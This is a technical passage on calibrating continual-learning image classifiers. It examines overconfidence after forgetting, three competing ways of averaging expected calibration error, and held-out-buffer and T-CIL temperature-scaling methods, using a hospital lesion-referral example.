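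High confidence also becomes less reliable among predictions with large margins. The researchers split the larger-margin half of the predictions by confidence. For the continual network, the best temperature was 2.26 for the less confident predictions and 3.32 for the more confident ones. For the jointly trained network, the two temperatures were almost equal, at 1.94 and 2.03.

After the model forgets, its confidence is most inflated for predictions above the hospital's referral threshold, even though the referral rule is based on the assumption that these predictions are the safest.

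### Can forgetting cause underconfidence?

An introductory figure in a paper by Li and colleagues describes the opposite pattern. As training continues, accuracy on the class "cat" falls and, according to the caption, confidence falls "much faster". This would make a network underconfident.

Their own results for plain fine-tuning contradict this. On Split MNIST, the network ended with an accuracy of 19.9% and an ECE of 70.3%. At least 50.4 points of that ECE must come from overconfident bins. The gap in an underconfident bin is accuracy minus confidence, which cannot exceed the bin's accuracy, so underconfident bins can contribute at most 19.9 points in total. If every bin was overconfident, average confidence was about 90%. The same lower bound on overconfidence is 64.5 points on Split CIFAR-100 and 56.7 on EuroSAT.

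The figure's caption does not fit Li and colleagues' definition of confidence as the highest probability, which is that of the predicted class. The figure would make more sense if "confidence" meant the probability of the class "cat". In the tenth-task example, the probability of the correct old class falls from 0.8 to 0.16, while confidence as they define it rises to 0.84.

The Split MNIST result also shows that the class-frequency offset is only part of the explanation. The offset raises the logits of both digits in the newest pair equally, so it can explain why the network always picks one of them, but not why it picks that one with such high confidence. In the last task, every training image showed one of these two digits, and the network learned to tell them apart with high confidence. It probably also picks one of the two with high confidence when an image shows an older digit, although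 both answers are wrong.

On Li and colleagues' Atari benchmark, it is unclear whether the network was overconfident or underconfident overall. The network learns to choose actions in five video games in sequence, with the same list of possible actions throughout. Plain fine-tuning reached 20.6% accuracy with an ECE of 34.6%, and underconfidence could account for up to 20.6 points of that error. Replay raised accuracy to 29.3% but also raised the ECE to 48.9%. On the other three benchmarks, replay improved both accuracy and ECE. Less forgetting therefore does not guarantee better calibration, at least when the tasks differ in their inputs rather than their classes.

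The network can be underconfident on old classes when the probability for new classes is divided among many of them. Suppose the correct probability is again 0.8 for the old class, but the remaining 0.2 is divided equally among ten new classes. In the tenth task, the offset multiplies each share of 0.02 by 20.5, which gives 0.41. The old class still has the highest value, so the prediction is correct, but confidence is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 4.1) = 0.16. The network is now 64 points underconfident, although the same offset made it 64 points overconfident when one new class was a strong competitor. An average over all images of a task can hide such cases because the two kinds of error partly cancel. However, the measured averages for old tasks show large overconfidence, so images of this kind cannot be the majority.

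A network can also be underconfident before it forgets anything. The CIFAR-10 network, for example, was underconfident by 2.7 points on its first task. A shared temperature can also cause underconfidence, as it did on the new task in the two-task example. When *MT-CC* applied a single temperature to all CIFAR-100 predictions and then examined two groups of them separately, one group was still overconfident and the other had become underconfident.

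Serra and Buettner's results fit this pattern. They fitted one temperature to a calibration buffer with images from every task. On the skin images, this reduced the average ECE from 16.5% to 14.3% but raised the ECE on the last task by 14.8 points. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the network was probably underconfident on the last task, which contains the rarest kinds of lesion. If so, the hospital would send doctors many images of these lesions that the network had classified correctly.

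## Measuring calibration across tasks

A correction can lower the average ECE while making calibration much worse on one task, as happened with the skin images. To notice this, researchers need separate results for each task after every round of training, because the network changes each time.

These results form a triangular grid. Each entry is the ECE on one task's test images after one round of training, so ten tasks give 55 entries. Each entry should also include accuracy and average confidence, which together show whether the network is overconfident or underconfident. It is safest to save the network's full set of probabilities for every test image after every task, because all the measures below can be calculated from them later. For Split CIFAR-100 this is fewer than four million numbers, or about 15 megabytes.

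### Three averages with the same name

Papers usually reduce the grid to one number and call it the average ECE. They do this in three ways:

- **Pooled error:** after the last task, sort the test predictions from all tasks into one set of bins and compute a single ECE.
- **Mean per-task error:** after the last task, compute an ECE for each task and average them.
- **Mean over stages:** after every task, compute the pooled ECE on all tasks so far, then average these values.

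Suppose a network learns three tasks with equally many test images and always has a confidence of 0.90. Its accuracy changes as follows:

| Trained up to | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 | Pooled ECE so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 87% | | | 3.0% |
| Task 2 | 70% | 88% | | 11.0% |
| Task 3 | 50% | 65% | 95% | 20.0% |

The pooled error at the end is 20.0%. The per-task errors are 40%, 25% and 5%, so their mean is 23.3%. The mean over stages is only 11.3%.

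With equally large test sets and the same bins, the pooled error cannot exceed the mean per-task error. It can be lower because overconfidence on one task can cancel underconfidence on another when their predictions share a bin, as it did completely in the earlier two-task example. The mean over stages is usually the lowest of the three. In one *MT-CC* experiment on CIFAR-100, for instance, the ECE rose from 2.2% after the first task to 8.0% after the tenth, but the paper's headline figure is the mean over stages, 4.5%.

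Serra and Buettner use the mean per-task error. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also define a mean per-task error in *SAMix*, a paper on a training method that blends pairs of images. *MT-CC* uses the mean over stages, and Hwang and colleagues probably do too. Li and colleagues report ECE "on the test set of all experiences" at the end of training, which probably means the pooled error, but they give no formula to confirm this.

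The abbreviation AECE is also used for two different measures. In Hwang and colleagues' paper and in *MT-CC* it means "adaptive" ECE, which forms the bins differently, while in the papers by Serra and Buettner and by Dang and colleagues it means "average" ECE. Both have been reported for T-CIL, Hwang and colleagues' method, which fits one temperature on stored training images after perturbing them so that the network misclassifies some. On Tiny-ImageNet, Hwang and colleagues report an adaptive ECE of 8.1% for T-CIL, and Serra and Buettner report an average ECE of 10.5%.

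### Other measures and what they catch

**Adaptive ECE** sorts the predictions by confidence and puts the same number in each bin. This helps when most predictions fall in the top bin. Suppose that bin holds 100 predictions with confidence 0.92, of which 97 are right, and 100 with confidence 0.99, of which 94 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.955, so the bin adds nothing to ordinary ECE. Bins of 100 predictions would separate the two groups and show a five-point gap in each. If a network is overconfident at every confidence level, the errors don't cancel and the choice of bins hardly matters. For uncalibrated replay on CIFAR-100, Hwang and colleagues measured an ECE of 27.66% with ordinary bins and 27.64% with adaptive ones.

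**Class-wise calibration error**, also called static calibration error, checks the probability of every class and not only that of the predicted one. For each class k, it sorts all N test images into bins by the probability of that class:

SCE = (1/K) Σₖ Σ_b (n_bk / N) × |acc(b,k) − conf(b,k)|

Here K is the number of classes, n_bk the number of images in bin b for class k, conf(b,k) their average predicted probability for class k, and acc(b,k) the share of them that belong to class k. This measure can detect a bias towards new classes that ECE misses. For example, suppose a network classifies 50 images of an old class and 50 of a new one, always with confidence 0.6. It predicts the new class 80 times, 45 of them correctly, and the old class 20 times, 15 of them correctly. Overall accuracy is 0.6, so the ECE is zero, but the class-wise error is 6%.

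Class-wise calibration error shrinks as the number of classes grows, because most classes get a probability near zero on most images. In *MT-CC*, uncalibrated replay has almost the same ECE on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (28.5% and 27.6%), but its class-wise error is 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and 1.35% on CIFAR-100. Class-wise errors are therefore not comparable between datasets with different numbers of classes, or between stages of class-incremental learning, where each task adds classes.

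**Negative log-likelihood**, the loss that temperature scaling minimises, can also be used to measure calibration. It needs no bins and penalises confident mistakes heavily. Serra and Buettner's uncalibrated CIFAR-10 network was right 64% of the time, yet its negative log-likelihood was 3.38. Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every image would have produced a better score of 2.30.

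Temperature scaling on new-task data reduced that loss by almost a third, to 2.33, but reduced the mean ECE by less than a tenth. The loss can fall much more than the ECE because a small drop in extreme confidence greatly reduces the loss on wrong answers. With two classes and a logit difference of 9.2, a temperature of 2 halves the loss on a wrong answer, from 9.2 to 4.6, but lowers confidence only from 0.9999 to 0.99.

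The **Brier score** is the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the truth (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), summed over the classes and averaged over the images. Each image scores between 0 and 2, so no single mistake can dominate the average. In the example with a logit difference of 9.2, the score falls only from 2.00 to 1.96.

Both scores depend on accuracy as well as calibration. This isn't a problem when comparing temperatures for one network, because changing the temperature doesn't change the predicted classes. When comparing two differently trained networks, a better score may only reflect higher accuracy.

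The measures can also rank methods differently. *MT-CC* combined T-CIL with ensemble temperature scaling, which blends scaled and unscaled outputs. On Tiny-ImageNet, the combination raised the ECE from 19.0% to 22.1% and the Brier score from 0.883 to 0.901, but lowered the class-wise error from 0.82% to 0.51%.

None of these measures gives the direction of the error. Dang and colleagues therefore add an overconfidence error, which counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and multiplies each gap by the bin's confidence. In one of their CIFAR-100 experiments the mean ECE was 10.6% but the average overconfidence error only 0.5%, so much of the remaining miscalibration was probably underconfidence. (Classifiers that return a set of candidate answers need another measure, coverage, which is the share of cases in which the set contains the right one.)

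### Changes on individual tasks

Serra and Buettner propose two measures of how a correction changes the ECE on individual tasks at the end of training. ΔLECE is the ECE on the latest task after the correction minus the ECE before it. Max ΔECE is the largest such change on any task. Negative values mean improvement, so a negative max ΔECE means that calibration improved on every task.

In the three-task example, average accuracy after the last task is 70%. One correction lowers every confidence to 0.70 to match that average, and another raises every confidence to 0.95 to match the accuracy on the newest task.

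| Measure | No correction | Matched to all tasks | Matched to newest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ECE | 20.0% | 0% | 25.0% |
| Mean per-task ECE | 23.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| ΔLECE (points) | | +20 | −5 |
| Max ΔECE (points) | | +20 | +5 |

The first correction looks perfect on pooled error, although it leaves the network underconfident by 25 points on the newest task. The second correction scores better on ΔLECE but worsens calibration on both old tasks. The same conflict occurs in real networks. In Serra and Buettner's tests on Tiny-ImageNet, T-CIL had the lowest mean ECE but raised the error on the latest task by 16.8 points.

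Measures of change in calibration error don't show how large the error still is. A correction that does nothing scores zero on both measures, even if confidence on the first task is 40 points too high. Max ΔECE also tends to rise with the number of tasks, because it is the largest of several noisy values.

### Small test sets and weak models

Even a perfectly calibrated network has an ECE above zero on a finite test set. If ten predictions have confidence 0.8, eight should be right, but often seven or nine will be right by chance, a gap of ten percentage points. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel.

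For N test images spread evenly over M bins, the expected error from chance alone is roughly

0.8 × s × √(M/N)

where s is the average of √(p(1 − p)) over the predictions and p is their confidence. If confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1, s is about 0.39. With ten bins, a perfectly calibrated network would then have these scores on Split CIFAR-100:

| Type of average | Test images behind each ECE | Average ECE from chance |
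|---|---|---|
| Pooled at the end | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Mean over stages | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1.6% |
| Mean per task at the end | 1,000 | 3.1% |

For a hospital with only 100 test images of a rare kind of lesion, the figure is about 10%.

Chance inflates the ECE most when calibration is good. If a bin is overconfident by 40 points, chance is about as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it, so the average hardly changes. This bias is therefore larger after a successful correction than before it, and it makes the best methods harder to compare.

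More bins make the problem worse, because each holds fewer predictions. In *MT-CC*, T-CIL's ECE on CIFAR-100 rose from 6.0% with 10 bins to 6.2% with 15 and 6.3% with 20. Some of this rise may be real miscalibration that wider bins had hidden. The ranking of the methods stayed the same, but the number of bins should still be fixed in advance. Dang and colleagues instead list the bin count among the settings they tuned, and chose 15 from 5, 10 and 15.

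A simulation can estimate how large an expected calibration error (ECE) chance alone would produce for a particular network. It randomly marks each test prediction "right" with a probability equal to its confidence, and "wrong" otherwise, then computes the ECE over all the predictions. The network is perfectly calibrated on these simulated results, so any ECE above zero comes from chance. Repeating the simulation a few hundred times gives a baseline for the real ECE.

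A poor classifier can also have a low ECE, for example if it always returns the overall class frequencies. Li and colleagues saw a milder case on Split CIFAR-100. Their method leaves the temperature in the network during later training. When they added temperature scaling with a calibration buffer to replay, the ECE fell from 38.4% to 14.6%, but accuracy fell from 40.4% to 15.3%.

### Why the same method scores differently in different papers

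Three papers report the ECE of uncalibrated experience replay on CIFAR-100, each with ten tasks of ten classes:

| Study | Average | Replay images | Network | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Over stages (probably) | 2,000 | 32 layers | 56.5% | 27.7% |
| Serra and Buettner | Per task, at the end | 4,000 | Slim, 18 layers | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Pooled, at the end (probably) | 4,000 | 110 layers | 40.4% | 38.4% |

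If the networks were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was accuracy plus ECE, or 84%, 81% and 79%. These figures differ much less than the accuracies. Hwang and colleagues report the highest accuracy with half the replay memory, probably in part because their average includes early stages with few classes to choose from. The difference between 35.6% and 38.4% may be due to chance, since the standard deviation over Li and colleagues' three runs was six points.

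The choice of network can affect calibration even more. *MT-CC* measured an ECE of 27.6% with the 32-layer network and 6.2% with a vision transformer, a much larger type of network, using the same 2,000 replay images. The transformer also raised accuracy from 56.5% to 91.0%. By comparison, the uncalibrated ECE rose only from 27.7% to 29.0% when Hwang and colleagues divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks instead of ten.

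T-CIL's results on Tiny-ImageNet vary just as widely:

| Study | Replay images | Accuracy | ECE before | ECE after T-CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | 4,000 | 31.5% | 32.6% | 8.1% |
| Serra and Buettner | 1,000 | 22.8% | 38.1% | 10.5% |
| *MT-CC* | 2,000 | 29.4% | 45.7% | 19.0% |

The replay memory in *MT-CC* is half the size of Hwang and colleagues', but this probably does not explain its higher error, because Serra and Buettner used an even smaller memory and got a much lower error, although they average differently. Before any correction, the *MT-CC* networks were also far more overconfident than Hwang and colleagues', though their accuracy was only about two points lower. Differences in training may have contributed, since the two papers describe different optimisers. T-CIL removed about three quarters of the error in the first two studies and almost 60% in *MT-CC*,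 so the results are closer in relative terms than in final scores.

### What to report

- Accuracy, average confidence and ECE for every task after every round of training
- The formula for any average, with both the pooled and the mean per-task error at the end
- The number and type of bins, the number of test images per task and the ECE expected from chance
- Negative log-likelihood or the Brier score, and class-wise error if the network may favour new classes
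- The change in ECE on the latest task and the worst change on any task
- The task split, network, training settings and replay memory, with uncalibrated results from the same runs and the variation between runs

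## Keeping held-out examples from earlier tasks

The most direct way to calibrate a continual learner on its old tasks is to keep a calibration buffer. Li and colleagues call this Replayed Calibration. It repeats four steps for every task:

1. Split the new task's data into a training set and a validation set.
2. Train the network on the training set, together with the replay memory if there is one.
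3. Fit the correction on the new validation set and the calibration buffer combined.
4. Copy part of the new validation set into the buffer.

The correction can be temperature, vector or matrix scaling. For example, when the hospital adds dermatofibromas, it runs its stored validation images of nevi and vascular lesions through the retrained network and fits the temperature to all three classes. The stored images provide the missing data from earlier tasks, and refitting keeps the correction suited to the retrained network.

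Replayed images cannot substitute for held-out ones. In *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route*, Larue (2026) tested a network with a replay memory of 200 images on CIFAR-100. After the last task, the network assigned almost every replayed image to a class from the right task, but did so for only 42.8% of test images.

### Results with and without the buffer

Li and colleagues tested the method on Split MNIST, Split CIFAR-100, EuroSAT (five tasks with two types of land use each) and Atari (five games with 200,000 examples each). They held out 20% of each task's data for validation, or 10% on EuroSAT. They trained networks with plain fine-tuning, experience replay and DER++, a replay method that also stores the network's earlier logits and trains it to reproduce them. They tried all three corrections with each training method, fitted with and without the buffer, giving 36 comparisons, each averaged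 over three runs.

Replayed Calibration lowered ECE in 34 of the 36 cases, although the paper says it "always improves calibration". The exceptions are temperature scaling for DER++ on Split MNIST, where the buffer raised ECE from 1.25% to 1.43%, and vector scaling for fine-tuning on Atari, where it raised ECE from 26.4% to 29.2%. Both increases are small relative to the variation between runs, and so are some of the 34 improvements.

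Compared with no correction, corrections fitted on new-task data alone lowered ECE in only 16 of the 36 cases, so they made calibration worse more often than they improved it. Corrections fitted using the buffer lowered ECE in 31 cases.

The table shows the results on Split CIFAR-100.

| Training | Correction | ECE, new-task data only | ECE, with buffer | Accuracy, new-task data only | Accuracy, with buffer |
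|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay (uncorrected: ECE 38.4%, accuracy 40.4%) | Temperature | 23.7% | 14.6% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| | Vector | 50.1% | 26.0% | 35.0% | 46.8% |
| | Matrix | 49.8% | 27.1% | 34.7% | 46.4% |
| DER++ (uncorrected: ECE 36.5%, accuracy 35.2%) | Temperature | 28.4% | 27.5% | 32.8% | 41.8% |
| | Vector | 34.6% | 9.6% | 23.3% | 34.3% |
| | Matrix | 37.3% | 8.5% | 19.0% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuning (uncorrected: ECE 72.4%, accuracy 7.9%) | Temperature | 67.1% | 61.3% | 8.0% | 8.2% |
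| | Vector | 65.9% | 25.7% | 8.0% | 10.6% |
| | Matrix | 63.6% | 22.0% | 8.1% | 12.0% |

The buffer made the largest difference to vector and matrix scaling, because once the fitting data includes old images, these corrections can no longer lower the old classes' logits without worsening the fit.

For plain fine-tuning, the buffer did little to help temperature scaling. ECE stayed above 60% on all three class-incremental benchmarks, although a single temperature can do better even when the network has forgotten almost everything. For example, the Split CIFAR-100 network was right about 8% of the time, so a temperature high enough to make all 100 classes equally likely would have lowered its confidence to 1% and its ECE to about 7%.

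The fits may have stopped too early. Li and colleagues ran each one for 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.01 or less. If a step changes the temperature by about the learning rate, as is typical of some common optimisers, each fit can raise the temperature by only about 1. This limit would affect vector scaling less, because 100 such steps can lower a multiplier from 1 to almost 0. That would explain why vector scaling reached 25.7% while temperature scaling stayed at 61.3%.

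Matrix scaling is also sensitive to these settings. When it was applied to a network trained on all CIFAR-100 classes together, the ECE ranged from about 10% to 60% depending on the learning rate.

### Keeping the correction during later training

On Split CIFAR-100, temperature scaling lowered the accuracy of replay because Li and colleagues left the fitted temperature T in place when they trained on the next task, so the training loss depended on the logits divided by T.

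With two classes and T = 1, a logit margin of 4 gives a confidence of 0.982. With T = 3, the network needs a margin of 12 to reach the same confidence. Training on the next task therefore pushes the network to enlarge its margins, which undoes the correction. The larger weight changes may also increase forgetting, although the study did not test this.

The networks trained on all classes at once support this account. They had no further training after the fit, and their accuracy was almost the same with temperature scaling (64.7%) as without it (64.4%). But a retained temperature sometimes raises accuracy. With replay on Split MNIST, accuracy rose from 91.0% to 94.2%, and for DER++ on Split CIFAR-100, temperature scaling with the buffer raised it from 35.2% to 41.8%. Retaining the temperature effectively changes the training method, and the effect on accuracy is hard to predict.

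In one experiment, with DER++ and matrix scaling on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues compared keeping the correction with discarding it before each new task. When they discarded it, the network forgot everything after the first task and had to learn it again. Keeping the correction gave higher accuracy and a lower ECE, so they kept it in all their other experiments.

This is weak support for such a general choice. Discarding the correction should leave ordinary DER++ training, which does not forget so completely, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The result is also little evidence about temperature scaling. If the temperature is not used in training and only adjusts the network's final output, accuracy with replay stays at 40.4%.

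Serra and Buettner tested Replayed Calibration in this purely post-hoc form, with one temperature. All the corrections they compared have the same accuracy, so any change in ECE comes from confidence alone. The table gives the mean per-task ECE at the end of training and how much ECE on the latest task changes when the fit includes the buffer.

| Dataset | No correction | New-task data only | With buffer | Change on latest task (points) |
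|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 27.9% | 12.2% | +7.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.6% | 35.4% | 10.0% | +6.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 38.1% | 39.5% | 14.5% | +7.2 |
| Blood cells | 16.5% | not tested | 9.9% | +12.5 |

This is better evidence for the buffer than the original study. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling with the buffer removed over 70% of the calibration error, but it worsened calibration on the latest task, as in the two-task example. All the fits together took 24 seconds on CIFAR-100 and about six minutes on Tiny-ImageNet, so computing time is no obstacle.

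### When the correction also repairs predictions

Vector and matrix scaling can change the predicted class, so fitting them on old examples can also improve accuracy. In the earlier tenth-task example, unequal class frequencies made the network pick a new class instead of the correct old one. If the fitting data contain enough images of old classes, vector scaling can learn to subtract the surplus of 3.0 from the new class's logit.

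Part of the drop in ECE therefore comes from better accuracy. With replay on Split CIFAR-100, vector scaling with the buffer lowered ECE by 12.4 points compared with no correction and raised accuracy by 6.4 points. If the networks were overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so average confidence fell by about six points and about half the improvement came from more correct answers. Users benefit from both changes, but readers who see only the ECE results would attribute the whole gain to calibration.

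The share of the improvement that comes from lower confidence varies. For DER++ on Split CIFAR-100, matrix scaling with the buffer lowered ECE by 27.9 points while accuracy rose by only 2.1. With replay on Atari, vector scaling with the buffer cut ECE from 48.9% to 13.8%, although accuracy fell slightly, from 29.3% to 27.8%. The possible actions are the same in every Atari game, so the network has no new classes to favour. Almost all the improvement must therefore come from lower confidence.

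The paper probably misreports one accuracy. For fine-tuning with vector scaling on Split MNIST, it lists 34.85% both with and without the buffer. If a network with that accuracy is overconfident throughout, its ECE cannot exceed 65.2%, but the paper reports an ECE of 73.6% without the buffer. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how much the buffer improved accuracy in that case.

Researchers used held-out examples from old tasks to correct predictions before anyone used them for calibration. *Large Scale Incremental Learning* (2019) splits the stored examples of old classes into training and validation sets, and uses the validation set to fit a small linear correction for the classifier's bias towards new classes. When the classifier learned CIFAR-100 in steps of 20 classes, this correction raised accuracy at every step.

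### How many examples to keep, and which ones

Fitting a single temperature takes little data. In the earlier two-task example, the fit sets confidence equal to accuracy on the fitting data, so its error is the sampling error of that accuracy. For m examples and an accuracy of a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m). With an accuracy of 0.775, this is 5.9 percentage points for 50 examples, 3.0 for 200 and 1.3 for 1,000. A few hundred examples in total, across all tasks, are enough to remove an overconfidence of 20 or 30 points.

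Serra and Buettner varied the buffer size for their method, which adjusts the temperature to each task. When they kept between 20% and 50% of each CIFAR-100 validation set, ECE stayed between 7.4% and 7.8%. A single temperature has fewer parameters to fit, so it should not need more data than their method does. In their main experiments on this dataset, they kept 40% to match the 4,000 images in the replay memory. Uncompressed, 4,000 CIFAR-100 images take up only about 12 megabytes.

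More complex calibration methods need more held-out examples. Vector scaling fits an offset for each class, and a buffer with only two or three images per class provides little information for estimating it. Fitting each task separately also leaves fewer examples for each fit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) found in *Continual Calibration* that, for sets of candidate answers from language models, coverage fell short of the target by 4.8 points with 50 examples per task, 1.8 with 200 and 0.6 with 1,000.

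The mix of examples matters as much as their number. Replayed Calibration combines the buffer with the whole validation set of the current task, which can give the new task too much weight. Suppose the two-task fit uses 1,000 images from the new task, where the classifier's accuracy is 0.95, and 200 from the old task, where it is 0.60. Accuracy on the combined set is 0.89, so the fit gives T = 1.9. If the two tasks are equally common in use, overall accuracy is 0.775 and the right temperature is 3.2. Counting each old image five times in the loss would correct this without any new data.

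Vector scaling has the same problem with class frequencies. If the fitting data contain 100 images of each new class and 25 of each old one, the scaling is fitted as if each new class were four times as common as each old one. In the tenth-task example, this would give the old and new class probabilities of 0.5 each, when the correct values are 0.8 and 0.2. The fitting data should therefore contain the classes in the proportions expected in use, or the loss should weight the classes to match those proportions. A hospital that mostly sees nevi would weight them more heavily than one that specialises in rare lesions.

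Choosing the held-out examples at random within each class is safest. Some replay methods use herding, which picks examples whose average features are close to the class average. These examples may well be easier to classify than typical images, in which case a temperature fitted on them would be too low.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that herding helps little. *TOOD* (2026) uses stored examples to adjust scores for detecting inputs that belong to none of the learned classes. Replacing random, class-balanced selection with herding changed its average detection score by only 0.02 points. On CIFAR-10, the results were unstable with fewer than 20 stored examples and hardly improved beyond 100. But the method only needs medians and similar statistics for each task, so these results do not directly apply to fitting a temperature.

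### Would the examples do more good in training?

Many developers already hold out a validation set for each task, to choose training settings or decide when to stop training. If they keep part of it for the buffer instead of deleting it, the network loses no training data and the buffer needs only extra storage. If total storage is fixed, each example in the buffer leaves room for one fewer in the replay memory.

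Hwang and colleagues found that reserving 25% of a fixed 2,000-image memory for validation lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 56.25% to 53.56%. Each old class then has a quarter fewer training examples. With random sampling from all available data, this multiplies the odds in favour of new classes by a further 4/3.

Holding out images of new classes reduces accuracy much less than holding out images of old ones. When Hwang and colleagues enlarged the validation set for each new task from 100 to 1,000 images, accuracy fell only from 57.0% to 56.1%, which is not much more than the variation between runs. Each new task has 5,000 images, so many are left for training after some are held out. In the tenth task, the memory has only about 22 images of each old class.

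The 2.7-point loss may also be larger than necessary. The reserved quarter of the memory held 500 images, but the error formula suggests that 200 would be enough for a single temperature if a standard error of about three points is acceptable. Reserving only 200 should reduce the loss, though Hwang and colleagues report no result for smaller shares.

More training examples also improve calibration, but by less per example. In the ImageNet experiments in *MT-CC*, doubling the replay memory to 10,000 images raised accuracy by 8.4 points and lowered uncorrected ECE by 7.5 points. In Serra and Buettner's CIFAR-100 experiment, a calibration buffer of about 4,000 images lowered ECE by 25 points and left accuracy unchanged. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ, but it suggests that extra labeled examples should go to training if accuracy is the main concern, and that a small number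 should go to calibration if people will act on the confidence scores.

The answer is less clear for vector and matrix scaling, because these corrections can use held-out labels to improve accuracy. The 6.4-point gain from vector scaling with replay is larger than the loss Hwang and colleagues measured. However, Li and colleagues gave the corrected network extra stored examples and did not test a replay memory enlarged by the same number, so their result does not show whether the labels are better used for correction or for replay.

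Privacy rules can determine the choice of method regardless of accuracy. A rule against keeping patients' images forbids both a replay memory and a calibration buffer. Storing only the logits of old images doesn't solve the problem, because the next round of training makes them out of date and computing new ones requires the images. If a hospital may keep images but must delete them when a patient withdraws consent, a buffer is easier to manage than a replay memory. The hospital can remove the image from the buffer and refit the correction in seconds, whereas an image used for training has already influenced the network's weights.

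## Calibrating without held-out examples from earlier tasks

A network trained with replay has labelled images of every old class in its memory. But a temperature fitted on those images would be too low, because the network has trained on them and classifies nearly all of them correctly.

In a method for calibrating on unlabelled data, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *PseudoCal*, split the temperature-scaling loss into two parts, which helps explain the problem:

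L(T) = (N_c / N) × L_c(T) + (N_w / N) × L_w(T)

Here the network classifies N_c of the N examples correctly and N_w wrongly, with average losses L_c and L_w respectively. Lowering the temperature makes the network more confident, which reduces the loss on correctly classified examples but increases it on misclassified ones. If hardly any examples are misclassified, the correctly classified ones determine the fitted temperature.

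In the earlier two-task example, the network's accuracy was 0.95 on the new task and 0.60 on the old one, every logit margin was 4, and the best shared temperature was 3.2. Suppose its accuracy on the stored images of both tasks is 0.998. Fitting the temperature to those images gives T = 0.64, which widens the gap between confidence and accuracy on the old task from 38.2 points without correction to 39.8. Margins may well be larger on images the network has trained on. If they were twice as large, T would be 1.3, still far below the 3.2 needed.

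DER, the expanding network from the earlier comparison (unrelated to DER++), forgets less but has the same problem. Hwang and colleagues found that it also classified almost all its stored CIFAR-100 images correctly.

### How T-CIL makes stored images harder

T-CIL slightly alters the stored images so that the network misclassifies some of them, and then fits the temperature on the altered images. It needs only the replay memory and a small new-task validation set. The difficulty is deciding how much to alter the images. The validation set indicates how hard the new-task images should be, but there is no such guide for the old tasks. T-CIL therefore uses the same step size for all images and pushes old and new ones in different directions:

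1. Fit a temperature on the new-task validation set. This is the target temperature.
2. Run the stored images through the network and average the feature vectors of each class. A feature vector is the list of values that the network passes to its last layer.
3. Choose a wrong class for each stored image. For a new-task image, this is the class whose average is farthest from the image's feature vector. For an old-task image, it is the nearest class other than its own.
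4. Search for the step size at which the altered new-task images give the target temperature.
5. Alter all stored images with this step size and fit the final temperature on them, using their original labels.

For an image x with label y, the wrong class y′ and the altered image x′ are

y′ = argmax ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖ over c ≠ y, if x is from the new task

y′ = argmin ‖φ(x) − μ_c‖ over c ≠ y, if x is from an old task

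x′ = x − ε × sign(∇ₓ L(x, y′))

Here φ(x) is the feature vector, μ_c its average over class c, ε the step size and L(x, y′) the loss if y′ were the correct class. The gradient ∇ₓL describes how each pixel value affects this loss. T-CIL uses only the gradient's sign, so it changes almost every pixel value by exactly ε, in the direction that makes y′ more likely. This is a standard way to create adversarial examples, which are images altered to make a network fail.

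Pushing an image towards a distant class rarely changes the prediction, so ε must be fairly large for the new-task images to reach the target temperature. The same ε moves many old-task images into a neighbouring class, which mimics forgetting.

### One run with illustrative numbers

The following run reuses the two-task example, with invented accuracies on altered images. For simplicity, all margins stay at 4, so T depends only on accuracy. Accuracy on the new-task validation set is 0.95, which gives a target temperature of 1.36. The search starts with the range from 0 to 1 and tries the midpoint at each step. If the fitted temperature is above the target, the search keeps the lower half of the range. Otherwise, it keeps the upper half.

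| ε tried | Accuracy on altered new-task images | Fitted T | Remaining range for ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 19.9 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 4.7 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 0 to 0.125 |
| 0.063 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 0.063 to 0.125 |
| 0.094 | 0.92 | 1.64 | 0.063 to 0.094 |
| 0.078 | 0.945 | 1.41 | 0.063 to 0.078 |

After two more steps, ε is 0.074, accuracy is 0.95 and T is 1.36. T-CIL then uses the same ε to push the old-task images towards their nearest classes, and accuracy on them falls to, say, 0.65. With equal numbers of stored images from both tasks, overall accuracy is 0.80 and the final temperature is 2.9.

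The network's real accuracy over both tasks is 0.775, so a confidence of 0.80 is only 2.5 points too high. Fitting the temperature on the new task alone leaves confidence 17.5 points too high. The 2.5-point error is small because the network's accuracy on the altered old images is 0.65, close to its real accuracy of 0.60 on the old task. The algorithm does not check that these two accuracies are close, because it has no held-out images from old tasks.

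### Results and the importance of direction

For models trained with experience replay, Hwang and colleagues reduced the average ECE from 27.7% to 5.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 32.6% to 8.1% on Tiny-ImageNet. The reduction on CIFAR-10 was smaller, from 28.2% to 17.7%. Accuracy hardly changed, since the method only removes a small validation set from each new task's training data. With just 100 validation images, the ECE on CIFAR-100 was 6.9%, and with 1,000 it was 5.3%.

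They also tested three other rules for choosing the wrong class on CIFAR-100:

| Wrong class for each stored image | ECE |
|---|---|
| Random | 15.1% |
| Nearest for all images | 16.4% |
| Farthest for all images | 14.5% |
| Farthest for new tasks, nearest for old ones (T-CIL) | 5.7% |

The first three results are close to the 16.3% from ordinary temperature scaling on new-task data. This is expected because the search adjusts ε until the new-task images reproduce the new-task temperature. Old images perturbed in the same way become about as hard to classify as the new ones, so the final temperature hardly changes. Almost all of T-CIL's advantage over new-task scaling therefore comes from perturbing old and new images differently.

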